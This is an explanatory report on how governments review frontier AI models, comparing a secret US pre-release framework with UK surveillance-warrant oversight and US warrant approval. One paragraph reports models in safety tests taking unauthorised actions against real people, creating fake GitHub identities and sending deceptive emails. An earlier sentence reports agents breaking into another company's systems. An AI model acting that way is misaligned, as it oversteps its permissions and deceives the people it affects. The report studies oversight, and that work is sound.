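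The administration then declined to publish the framework. It is not classified, but one official said this did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. Outsiders know about it from people who attended the briefings, chiefly through Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

By their account, a covered model is one with closed weights, state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two. During the review of up to 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's employees would have only limited access. Officials from several agencies would conduct the review together. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

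Excluding open models is the oddest of these choices. A veto before release is most valuable when nobody can recall the copies, yet the framework covers only models that the developer can still withdraw. It reportedly adds that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. A practical explanation is that the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and a voluntary American framework has no power over them. American developers of open weights would have faced a burden that their main rivals did not. Nolan found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether the exclusion would help them, since they would face fewer obstacles but customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval.

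The limit on staff access covers only a small part of internal use, which a launch veto usually misses. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems at a stage when, under this framework, the government would probably not yet have received the model. A 30-day restriction on a nearly finished model comes too late to prevent that kind of accident.

Secrecy soon became the main complaint. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only the companies have read it. The company that wrote to the government about a draft also knows what to prepare for, while a newcomer has to guess. *A secret AI review framework is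 an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) made this its main criticism and noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

Publishing the scheme's cyber benchmarks would let developers train their models to pass them and might show attackers what officials fear most. Trump's order already classifies those benchmarks. The same reasons for secrecy do not obviously apply to the procedure, the legal basis, or the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. On August 7, Protect Democracy requested documents on just those three subjects under the Freedom of Information Act, leaving out the classified thresholds.

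It sued four agencies on September 1 after receiving nothing. By the middle of the month the government had handed over 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) wrote that he learned little more from the release than the names of two White House officials who had taken part in the discussions. Semafor reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had signed a letter asking the government to publish the framework. On October 13 it was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered and who had been allowed to read it.

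The secrecy makes it hard to tell whether officials have used the framework at all. The obvious test case was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in phases on September 3. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported the launch without mentioning a government review. The phased release doesn't show whether officials used the framework, because companies were staging releases long before officials asked them to.

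Conner asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, and people briefed on it could not tell Axios whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, so at least one foreign government body was still testing OpenAI's models a month after the White House finished the framework.

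### How the two interventions compare

The main differences are these.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials acted | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Form | Export-control directive | Request |
| Notice | Ninety minutes | Days at least, after earlier talks |
| Reason given | Unspecified security concern, later explained as a jailbreak | Capability similar to Mythos |
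| Evidence shown | Verbal, then the Amazon report | No specific fault |
| Route of appeal | Negotiation with Commerce | Negotiation with the White House and Commerce |
| Cost | Nearly three weeks offline for all customers, and more false alarms afterwards | Thirteen days' delay for all but about 20 companies |
| Result | Return with a new classifier and security commitments | Broad release |

Post hoc review was fast, and officials were willing to use it on a popular product. Based on one report, they suspended a model that Anthropic said was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which raises the worry that they acted too readily. The speed also depended a good deal on luck, because the warning came from researchers at another company and reached the government within days of the launch.

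The suspension was also more disruptive per day than the delay, because Anthropic's customers had begun to build a new model into their work when they lost it on a Friday evening, while OpenAI's customers were only waiting for something they had never had. A government that expects to intervene does less damage if it does so before launch, provided it knows by then what it is looking for.

Officials do not appear to have known that in OpenAI's case. They acted on a general level of capability, and nothing in the public record suggests that the delay uncovered anything. It may have, or the threat of scrutiny may already have led OpenAI to spend more on safeguards. When officials publish no findings, outsiders cannot tell whether a delay helped.

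Neither intervention dealt with a problem that the UK's institute soon found in both models. In cybersecurity tests in July, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Nolan reports that the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off some safeguards, and the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours. Still, the models took these actions by themselves, whereas US officials had asked whether a criminal could misuse them. The quality of a check depends on what the checker thinks to look for, whether the check happens before or after release.

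Timing is not the only possible explanation for the differences between the cases. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, in which it tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI had signed a contract to supply AI for the department's classified systems. Officials may have treated Anthropic more harshly because of that dispute, because they were worried about a specific jailbreak, or because its model was already on the market. Two cases are not enough to separate these explanations.

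### Is this licensing without a statute?

Critics from different parts of the political spectrum argue that the government now licenses frontier models without a law authorizing it. Timothy Lee, a technology journalist, had been waiting to see whether Anthropic was a special case, and concluded that it was not as soon as the request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 became public (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*).

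Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest version of the argument. Conner concedes that no single step creates a licence, but argues that the administration now does what a licensing authority does. It sets the standard a model must meet, and decides who may have it early and when everyone else may have it. He also argues that the order to Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and that OpenAI's agreement two weeks later shows that the threat worked.

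Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reaches a similar conclusion. He told Fortune that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and that he expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's AI policy. Thierer objects to regulation itself as well as the secrecy, whereas Conner wants Congress to give the executive a power to restrict models.

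The government says participation is voluntary. Trump's order explicitly disclaims licensing, companies helped shape the framework, and those that attended the August meeting agreed to it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The timing gives the government's position some support. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's models were suspended, so the suspension cannot be the only reason OpenAI cooperated.

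A licence, in the strict sense, is a permission without which an action is unlawful. Commerce required one for foreigners' access to Anthropic's two models and removed the requirement 18 days later. No comparable rule covered GPT-5.6, so as far as the public record shows, OpenAI could have lawfully launched it to everyone on June 26. The request was therefore not an ex ante veto, which has to be binding.

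Whether it was binding in practice depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. Commerce could have issued a second directive that evening, and everyone involved knew it. Anthropic's experience suggests that a company given such a directive would switch off its model before contesting the order. The government might equally have accepted a refusal, given how much it says it wants American companies to lead. As long as every large developer cooperates, participation alone can't show whether companies are volunteering or responding to a threat. Google's decision to give officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July is consistent with either explanation.

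A refusal would also have brought in the courts, which have yet to rule on whether export law applies to making a model available to the public. Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, expects the courts to decide these disputes eventually. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Ball's argument that the most important legal questions in AI now concern free speech under the First Amendment. If making, distributing and using a language model are forms of expression, then a government that holds back a model is restraining speech in advance, which American courts are very reluctant to allow. Ball admits that national security concerns will make such a claim difficult, and asks who outside the AI companies would have standing to bring it.

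A developer has little reason to test the point in court. Litigation takes months, new models arrive every few weeks, and the company would be suing an agency whose goodwill it needs for its next release. Anthropic disputed the order but restored access to its models by negotiating. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, suggests that developers and their customers consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar directive without cutting off Americans, which would make the directive much less disruptive and perhaps easier for officials to issue.

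Critics worry most about favouritism. Conner imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or that delays one company's model while approving a competitor's. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, and Conner acknowledges that another administration might have taken the same action against Mythos. But if the criteria are unpublished, outsiders cannot tell an unfair decision from a fair one. Protect Democracy adds that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify."

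The companies and their critics want fairly similar replacements. Anthropic asks for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-sponsored one of the bills that followed, wants a civilian agency rather than the national security agencies to do the work, and to do it in the open. Thierer and others who distrust licensing in any form would object to all of these proposals.

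According to public records, officials examined or restricted three models by name under the new approach, counting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one. All three eventually reached their intended users. This 100% approval rate is almost useless as evidence because nobody outside the government knows how many models developers have submitted since August, what officials asked them to change, or whether any company quietly dropped a release.

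## How well has the UK's judicial commissioner system worked?

Judicial commissioners approve nearly every warrant that reaches them. In 2024 they refused 13 of about 7,215 applications, according to the tables in IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). The system's two most serious failures arose because MI5, the domestic security service, had given its overseers a false picture of its own conduct, not because a judge had misread an application.

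Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, heads the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) as the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. IPCO includes both the judicial commissioners who approve warrants and the inspectors who later visit the agencies, so one office exercises the ex ante veto and carries out much of the post hoc review. Unlike the American framework for AI models, IPCO works under a published statute and publishes its counts.

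### How the double lock works

An officer who wants to listen to someone's calls or hack their phone first writes an application. The officer identifies the target, explains why the investigation needs the material, and estimates the intrusion on other people, such as relatives who use the same phone. The officer must also say whether the operation is likely to pick up legal advice or a journalist's confidential material.

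The application goes first to the person who can issue the warrant. For interception, that is a minister, usually the Home Secretary for MI5 and the police, and the Foreign Secretary for the overseas agencies. For police hacking, known in law as targeted equipment interference, it is a chief constable or someone of similar rank. This person must decide that the warrant is necessary for a recognised purpose, such as national security or preventing serious crime, and that the intrusion is proportionate to the likely benefit.

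A judicial commissioner then reviews both conclusions and, except in an emergency, must approve the warrant before it is issued. To continue after six months, the agency needs both approvals again.

The standard of review has been controversial since Parliament debated the bill. Commissioners must apply the principles of judicial review, in which a judge asks whether an official acted lawfully and does not simply substitute the judge's own preferred decision. In its weakest form, judicial review overturns only decisions that no reasonable official could have made. Liberty, a civil liberties organisation, and other critics feared that commissioners would check the minister's procedure but not the decision itself.

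In a 2018 advisory notice, the Commissioner's office rejected that weak form of review because it would not provide an independent safeguard. Commissioners instead test proportionality much as courts do in human rights cases, asking whether the aim is important enough, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. For example, a commissioner considering a warrant to hack a suspect's laptop can ask why phone records would not be enough. But the commissioner still starts from the minister's reasoning and is unlikely to second-guess an assessment of how dangerous a hostile state is.

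In one case IPCO describes, an anonymous caller rang a regional newspaper's landline to report the location of two explosive devices. To identify the caller, the police asked for one hour of the newspaper's incoming call data. Other callers in that hour might have been genuine sources, so a commissioner had to approve the request and did so.

A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons. The minister or chief constable can then drop the application, improve it, or ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide. There is no further appeal if the Commissioner also refuses. IPCO's annual report gives the number of refusals but not the reasons, so outsiders cannot learn from it what a defective application looks like.

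### Before, shortly after, and only afterwards

Parliament gave judicial commissioners a veto over only some covert powers. Their office reviews some actions before they begin, some within days, and others only through inspections.

| Power | When someone independent looks at it | What they can do | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interception and hacking warrants | Before the operation begins | Refuse the warrant | 2,794 and 2,463 |
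| Urgent interception and hacking warrants | Within three working days of issue | End the warrant and order the agency to destroy the material | 264 and 565 |
| Long undercover police deployments | Inspection at nine months, approval at twelve | Refuse the renewal | 102 renewals |
| Permission for an agent to commit crimes | After a notification, due within seven days | Raise concerns, but not cancel the permission | 739 |
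| Overseas operations under the Intelligence Services Act 1994 | At a later inspection | Criticise, and demand documents | 92 |

Urgent warrants exist because an agency may not have time to find a judge, for instance if a suspect is about to leave the country. The minister or chief constable issues the warrant at once, and a commissioner reviews it by the end of the third working day after that. If the commissioner refuses, the agency must stop. Even if the commissioner approves, the warrant expires after five working days unless the agency renews it.

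In 2024 about 9% of interception warrants and 19% of hacking warrants were urgent and so began under post hoc review, although people usually describe the system as prior approval. IPCO does not publish how many of these 829 urgent warrants commissioners later refused. The number cannot be more than nine, because they refused only nine interception and hacking applications of any kind.

Applicants may use an emergency route when they are only in a hurry. IPCO found this happening with requests for communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when and where, but not what they said. Staff at the Commissioner's office decide most of these requests, and they decide those graded "Priority 2" within six hours, faster than the rest. The share of requests graded Priority 2 more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, when it reached 25%. Inspectors found that some authorities were misusing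 the grade, and the extra work delayed routine requests. After IPCO raised this with the police, the share fell to 18% by November.

Undercover police officers are deployed before a commissioner's approval is needed. A senior officer authorises the deployment and notifies the Commissioner's office. If the police want to continue beyond a year, an inspector examines the operation and writes a report, and a commissioner then decides whether to approve the renewal. Commissioners approved all 482 renewals between 2020 and 2024, but they had an independent account of what the police had done so far, which no commissioner has when considering a new warrant.

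Criminal-conduct authorisations have the weakest check. Since 2021 a public authority has been able to permit an informant or undercover officer to take part in crime. A commissioner is told after the permission is given and can object, but cannot withdraw it. Typical cases are buying illegal drugs, firearms or stolen goods, and hiding an informant's pay from the benefits office because declaring it could expose the informant. The government opposed a judge's veto on the grounds that handlers know the agent's circumstances and may have to decide quickly.

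IPCO gives two different counts of these authorisations, 739 and 658, and commissioners received notifications about 1,018 people. Inspectors thought most of the paperwork was good, but they found that some authorisations were too vague for the agent to know which crimes they covered and that some notifications arrived late.

In 2024, ministers issued, without a commissioner's approval, 436 warrants for the intelligence agencies to interfere with property or radio signals. The double lock therefore covers less than its reputation suggests. It applies to the powers that Parliament thought most intrusive on people in the UK, but much covert work needs only a minister's or senior officer's decision.

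### What the commissioners decided in 2024

Most of the refusals concerned hacking, but the highest refusal rate was elsewhere.

| Application | Considered | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception | 3,059 | 1 | 0.03% |
| Targeted equipment interference (hacking) | 3,036 | 8 | 0.26% |
| Intrusive surveillance, such as bugging a home | 515 | 0 | 0% |
| Keeping legally privileged material | 144 | 3 | 2.1% |
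| Bulk personal datasets, class warrants | 90 | 1 | 1.1% |
| All other types with recorded refusals or zeros | 371 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 7,215 | 13 | 0.18% |

Commissioners also asked for more information in 93 cases, and approved most of them after the applicant supplied it or revised the application. If all 93 concerned applications in the table, commissioners questioned or refused about 1.5% of the applications they saw. The 93 cases don't include internal discussions with IPCO's lawyers, inspectors and panel of technical experts, whom commissioners can consult before they decide.

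Commissioners refuse requests to keep legally privileged material at a much higher rate than they refuse ordinary warrants. When an agency has collected a conversation between a lawyer and a client and wants to keep it, a commissioner must weigh the public interest in using it against the public interest in confidentiality. From 2018 to 2024 commissioners approved 853 of 872 such requests and refused about 2%. One possible reason for the higher rate is that the commissioner can look at the actual material and its proposed use, whereas with a new warrant the commissioner has only a prediction of what the agency will find. There were only 19 refusals, though, and agencies may make more doubtful requests of this kind.

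This is also one of the few sets of refusal figures that IPCO publishes for several years, along with those for undercover renewals and communications data. The 2024 report gives no earlier totals to compare with the 13 refusals, so it cannot show whether commissioners are becoming stricter or more lenient.

In 2024, staff at the same office made 320,539 decisions on requests for communications data. They rejected only 65 (0.02%) but sent 29,129 (9%) back for the applicant to rework, so counting only rejections would miss nearly all of the scrutiny. The most common reason for sending a request back was that the applicant had not shown it was necessary, followed by problems with proportionality and then errors in dates and times. The share sent back was 11% in 2020 and 8% in 2023.

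The number of refused warrants may also understate how much scrutiny applications receive. Government lawyers and officials have usually worked on an application before a commissioner sees it, and nobody publishes how many applications they stop.

The number of warrants also understates how many people they affect. A "thematic" warrant can cover a group of people who share a common purpose without naming each one. IPCO reviewed these warrants in 2023 because agencies were interpreting the categories inconsistently. When agencies use a UK-US agreement to request data directly from American companies, commissioners now conduct a separate review the first time an agency targets someone who fits only a thematic warrant's general description. They conducted 3,265 of these reviews in 2024, more than the number of interception warrants.

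Bulk warrants, which let an agency collect data about very large numbers of people, are broader still. Each one lists the "operational purposes" for which analysts may examine the data. IPCO found that the agencies rely on the full list in the vast majority of their bulk warrants, and that nobody has ever applied to change one of the purposes. IPCO was satisfied that the purposes met the legal test but acknowledged that some may be too general. If they are, a commissioner's approval puts few specific limits on why analysts may examine the data.

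Judicial commissioners also have limited time for each application. In October 2024 Leveson cut their number from 15 to 13 and their annual commitment from 90 days each to 80, which reduced the total from 1,350 working days a year to 1,040. At the 2024 volume, each commissioner would have to decide about seven applications per working day, even with no other duties. IPCO expects no loss of service. Many applications are renewals or closely resemble earlier ones, so this average may be manageable, but it leaves a judge little time to investigate a claim that looks plausible on paper.

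The Home Office funds IPCO, although its own ministers sign many of the warrants that IPCO's commissioners review. It gave IPCO £15.31 million for 2025–26, about 4% less than the year before. Leveson warned that further cuts would probably mean fewer or shallower inspections, slower decisions on communications data, or both. A shortage of money is likely to weaken post hoc review first, because the law requires a commissioner's decision on every warrant under the double lock, while the depth of an inspection is largely discretionary.

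### What inspectors found afterwards

IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024. Of these, 157 were of police and other law enforcement agencies, 84 of local authorities, 53 of prisons, 36 of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence, four of the departments that grant warrants, and 59 of other public bodies.

The inspectors and the agencies' own checks found many small breaches. The three intelligence agencies reported 333 errors, up from 222 in 2023. MI5 accounted for most of the increase, because it had started auditing the reasons its staff recorded for searching bulk personal datasets. Most of those errors were typing mistakes. IPCO interprets the increase as a sign of closer checking. It was more worried about the National Crime Agency, whose reported errors in handling intercepted material rose from 18 to 47, with no sign of a decline by the end of the year.

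Some breaches were ones that no authoriser could have prevented. MI5 found that it had failed to cut off access to a covert camera after the authorisation lapsed. It then searched for similar cases and found ten more in which cameras had kept taking pictures or staff had been slow to cancel the authorisation. The original decisions may have been sound, but the failures happened later, and only a later review could discover them.

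A veto also cannot stop activity that nobody submits for approval. The housing ministry hired contractors to gather intelligence on companies that had failed to replace unsafe cladding. The contractors worked through intermediaries, who used a cover story to get information from 17 people. Legally, this made the intermediaries covert human sources, who need an authorisation, but the ministry had no procedure for granting one. Staff raised concerns in July 2023, and the ministry reported itself that October.

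A 2024 prison service application suggests why a second lock is useful. The service obtained an authorisation for intrusive surveillance although its written application did not clearly describe the planned conduct, the equipment or where the equipment would go. The Secretary of State had reportedly received an oral briefing instead. It looks as though a busy minister accepted this in place of the written detail the rules required. IPCO used the case to illustrate poor preparation.

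Sometimes the inspectors ruled against the agencies and the government then changed the rule. MI5 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had arrangements under which companies voluntarily handed over data, although an official code of practice barred agencies from inviting telecoms operators to disclose communications data in this way. The agencies argued that the companies' customers could expect such disclosures because the law allowed for them. Leveson called this "wholly unrealistic", since few customers know the legislation, and recorded an error against both agencies. But he accepted that nobody could follow the rule strictly, given how broadly the law defines a telecoms operator, and the government deleted it in June 2025. A critic could say that the agencies broke a safeguard and then got rid of it, though the change was made in public and after an independent official had ruled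 against them.

The 2025 annual report, published on October 29, 2026, shows how slowly an inspection finding can lead to action. In 2023 IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ to audit their USB sticks, laptops and similar devices, and both agencies were unable to account for a considerable number of them. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) reports that GCHQ now puts its losses "in the thousands", and that some of the devices may contain data obtained under the Investigatory Powers Act. IPCO wrote that GCHQ still did not understand the scale of the problem well enough. GCHQ says it has since acted on all the recommendations and describes the matter as a failure of record-keeping.

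Martin also describes mistakes that directly affected innocent people. GCHQ had a method for finding unknown suspects through their communications, but did not know that one unusual internet application made it unreliable. As a result, officers used counter-terrorism powers to stop and detain five people at ports or airports, copy the contents of their devices and take their biometric data. IPCO concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem.

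IPCO tells the victim of an error only if the error was serious, which means that it caused the person significant harm or prejudice and that telling them is in the public interest. It found no serious errors in 2024 and four in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026). The 2024 count excludes nine potentially serious errors involving communications data that IPCO investigated, in which police trying to reach people at risk of harm went to the wrong address. IPCO decided that none of the people at those addresses had suffered enough to meet the definition.

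### MI5's data, disclosed in 2019

In May 2019 the Home Secretary, Sajid Javid, told Parliament that MI5 had found compliance problems in a computer system that held material obtained under warrants. Agencies must restrict who can see and copy such material, and must delete it when they no longer have grounds to keep it. A minister may issue an interception warrant only if satisfied that these safeguards exist. Commissioners had relied on MI5's briefings about how it handled the data.

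Documents from a lawsuit by Liberty show that Lord Justice Fulford, the Commissioner at the time, described MI5's past handling of the data as "undoubtedly unlawful" and could not reconcile its briefings with what it had long known. He said MI5 was effectively in "special measures" and that his office would need more assurance than usual before it accepted that the agency's systems were fit for purpose.

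The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance, ruled on the matter in January 2023, in a claim by Liberty and the campaign group Privacy International. It found serious failings at MI5 from late 2014 to April 2019. It also found that the Home Office had ignored warning signs from late 2016 and failed to make adequate enquiries, so successive Home Secretaries had issued warrants unlawfully. After the double lock came into force during 2018, commissioners approved MI5 warrants without knowing about the problem. The tribunal did not quash the warrants or order MI5 to delete the data, because it thought this would damage national security.

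MI5's mishandling of surveillance data is the clearest evidence of false approvals under the double lock. The fault would not have appeared in any single application, because the grounds for watching a target could be good even if MI5 mishandled the data afterwards, but it would have been relevant to every application. Authorisers should therefore check an applicant's general systems as well as the case for each action.

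Post hoc review was not much quicker. The Commissioner's inspectors learned of the problem only when MI5 reported it early in 2019, years after MI5's own staff had become aware of it. Once Fulford knew, his veto gave him more power than an ordinary inspector, who could only have written a critical report. MI5 constantly needs new warrants and renewals, so a Commissioner who doubts its systems can threaten to withhold all of them. The tribunal had the legal power to undo the past approvals but declined to use it.

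### Agent X

Agent X was a violent neo-Nazi who worked as an informant for MI5 and abused women, one of whom the courts call Beth. In 2022 the government asked the High Court to stop the BBC from identifying him. MI5 testified that it had followed its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its agents are, but an MI5 officer had told a BBC journalist about X's role.

MI5 repeated the false account in three sets of court proceedings and to the Commissioner's office. An early draft of the inspectors' report on X contradicted MI5's evidence to the court, but the inspectors rewrote it after MI5 gave them false information, as the BBC reported in *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*.

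The government's first investigations were no better. The Home Secretary commissioned one inquiry and MI5 conducted another, and both cleared the agency of deliberate wrongdoing. In July 2025 the High Court rejected both and called for a new investigation under the Commissioner, according to the BBC's *MI5 false evidence was a serious failing, Cooper says*. Prime Minister Starmer told Parliament in *Provision of False Evidence by MI5* (2025) that the court had found MI5 misled the judges, the Commissioner and the special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers representing a party's interests in secret hearings.

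The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which was hearing Beth's own claim against MI5, wrote that the episode "must never happen again". The Centre for Women's Justice, whose lawyers act for Beth, says in *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal’s judgment on MI5’s false evidence* that the false evidence contributed to a wrong decision to let MI5 present its defence in secret. It adds that MI5 failed to disclose several of its internal policies.

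Sir John Goldring, the Deputy Commissioner, led the new investigation, which took a year. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) reports that he found serious and systemic failures. The officer who had spoken to the journalist knew the truth throughout and did not report it. Others at MI5 also knew, and X's file held evidence that should have prompted more questions. MI5's lawyers had not explained the duty of candour to the staff whose accounts went into its witness statements. MI5 twice gave the Commissioner's office a wrong assurance, and Goldring concluded that MI5 should certainly have checked further before the second.

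The double lock did not apply here, because MI5 authorises its own informants and no commissioner has to approve their recruitment. The case instead tests post hoc review, and the result is mixed. In 2022 the inspectors had found significant failings in how MI5 managed X, and they required immediate changes, which later inspections have tested. They were good at judging conduct that MI5 had recorded, but they failed to catch a false statement by people they trusted, even though they had drafted a report that contradicted it. The correction came from a journalist who had been part of the original conversation.

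Goldring's role is also open to question, because he has been a senior figure in the Commissioner's office since 2017 and was investigating an episode in which that office had changed its own report. However, the High Court wanted the office to run the inquiry, and few other people have both the independence and the security clearance to do so. In his published summary, he criticises MI5 harshly but says much less about why the inspectors gave way. The government has since announced plans to tighten oversight of MI5, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026).

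### The documents that the Foreign Office withheld

In November 2023 IPCO's inspectors visited the Foreign Office and asked for some documents that officials had cited in applications for overseas operations. The Foreign Office refused. On July 3, 2024, the day before the general election, the Foreign Secretary, David Cameron, confirmed the refusal because he said the documents were outside the Commissioner's remit. He offered a summary of the conclusions instead.

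IPCO says that no public authority had refused the Commissioner a document before. Leveson reviewed the question himself, decided that Cameron had been wrong, and used his legal powers to formally demand the documents from the new Foreign Secretary. The Foreign Office handed them over in September, ten months after the inspection, and has since supplied similar documents promptly.

The operations concerned needed a minister's approval but not a commissioner's. A commissioner who wants to see a document can refuse to approve a warrant until it arrives, which gives the applicant a strong reason to provide it quickly. An inspector reviewing an operation that has already gone ahead has no such advantage. Leveson prevailed because he had a statutory power to compel disclosure and because the government changed. It is hard to know how long the dispute would otherwise have lasted.

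Commissioners can also demand better information in later applications. IPCO thought MI5 was giving too little attention to how much stored data an American company might hand over about one email address. MI5 disagreed about what the UK-US agreement required. Leveson used his legal powers to make every agency state the period its request covered, which ended the practical dispute but did not settle what the agreement required.

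### Who thinks the system works

The favourable verdicts come mostly from people who run the system or depend on it. In IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report*, Leveson says he remains confident that his office provides "rigorous, independent scrutiny". In the annual report itself, he says overseers in other countries treat the UK as a benchmark. His evidence is the quality of applications, the inspectors' reports and the errors that agencies admit, which is good evidence of whether staff follow the rules but poor evidence of whether anyone is hiding something. The report praised the agencies' "strong culture of compliance" and left out Agent X, on the ground that IPCO had done no inspection work on the case that year.

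Dan Jarvis, the security minister, defended the Act at an IPCO event in November 2026, just before its tenth anniversary. He said IPCO checks that authorities use their powers only when doing so is necessary, proportionate and lawful, EconoTimes reports. He also cited more than 350,000 authorised requests for targeted communications data in 2025. IPCO's count was 346,998, and it is unclear how the two figures relate. The volume measures how much the police use the powers, but not how often requests should have been refused.

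When Parliament amended the Act in 2024, it kept the double lock and extended it to warrants for examining bulk datasets held by outside organisations. It also created a lighter regime for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, though commissioners still approve the authorisations. Legislators evidently thought that the agencies could work under judicial approval. Leveson has asked for broader reform because he finds the current patchwork of laws hard to apply and oversee.

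Courts test only whether a particular warrant was lawful. In 2020 the National Crime Agency obtained a warrant to hack EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that criminals used. People whose messages the agency had obtained argued that it needed a different kind of warrant. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected that argument in 2023, and the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in 2024. The warrant was therefore upheld after a much longer examination than any commissioner could have given it. But courts examine only the warrants that somebody discovers, and most targets of surveillance never learn that they were targets.

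Critics have had most success in court when they challenged general rules. After the European Court of Human Rights found that bulk interception gave journalists too little protection, the government changed the law in 2024 to require a commissioner's approval before analysts select confidential journalistic material from intercepted data. Litigation by Liberty and Privacy International also exposed the MI5 data failures. These cases are strong evidence about the safeguards they tested, but they do not show how commissioners handle routine applications.

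Privacy International's more recent criticism concerns what the law covers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, argues that the Act leaves "serious gaps" as the agencies adopt AI, and that they can escape many other safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. IPCO had already begun to ask about AI tools during its inspections. The disagreement is about whether the existing powers of review are enough, since commissioners cannot refuse anything that does not require a warrant.

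IPCO's willingness to take part in public arguments may also trouble some critics. Apple has challenged the government's power to issue notices that require companies to maintain the technical means to comply with warrants. Judicial commissioners must approve these notices. While the case was under way, IPCO used its annual report to object to the word "backdoor" and to defend the government's need for lawful access to encrypted data. It correctly noted that agencies would still need a separate authorisation to obtain anyone's data. But arguing that a power is useful makes it easier for opponents to doubt IPCO's future approvals.

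Nobody has measured how many warrants commissioners approved that they would have refused after a fuller examination, which is the most important number for judging the veto. The tribunal found a whole period of unlawful warrants, and inspectors find individual errors, but IPCO does not have a different commissioner decide a random sample of approved applications again, knowing what each operation produced. It may be getting closer to measuring this. Late in 2024 it started to upgrade its warrants system so that commissioners can flag particular warrants for inspectors to examine later, though budget cuts have stretched the project over several years.

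## How closely do American judges check warrant applications?

American judges approve almost every warrant application, and in Utah half of their decisions took about three minutes or less. The court that authorises spying on suspected foreign agents is more demanding, and in 2025 it changed or refused about two-fifths of applications. But when investigators checked some of the applications it had approved against the FBI's records, they found errors that no judge could have spotted by reading the applications.

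### Three minutes in Utah

Police in the United States usually need a warrant to search someone's home. An officer writes a sworn statement, called an affidavit, and a judge decides whether it establishes probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The suspect doesn't know about the application, because a warning would give them time to hide the evidence, so nobody argues against the warrant before the judge signs it.

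De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley's *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), the largest quantitative study of warrants to date, covers 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to nearly 120 Utah judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Utah's electronic system records, to the second, when a judge opens and decides each application. The researchers know of no other state that records the opening time, which is needed to separate the time a judge spends reading an application from the time it waits in a queue.

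Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission. Officers can revise and resubmit rejected applications, and judges eventually approved 98%. Officers submitted one application 17 times. These rates exclude applications that officers withdrew before a decision. Including them lowers the rates to 90% and 97%.

| Outcome | Number | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Mean, without extreme cases |
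|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 6:47 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 9:03 |

Judges took more than twice as long to deny an application as to approve one. In theory, denying should be quicker, because a judge can deny over one missing element but must find every element to approve. The researchers infer that judges expect to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong. Part of the gap may be time spent typing, because a judge who denies an application must also enter a reason.

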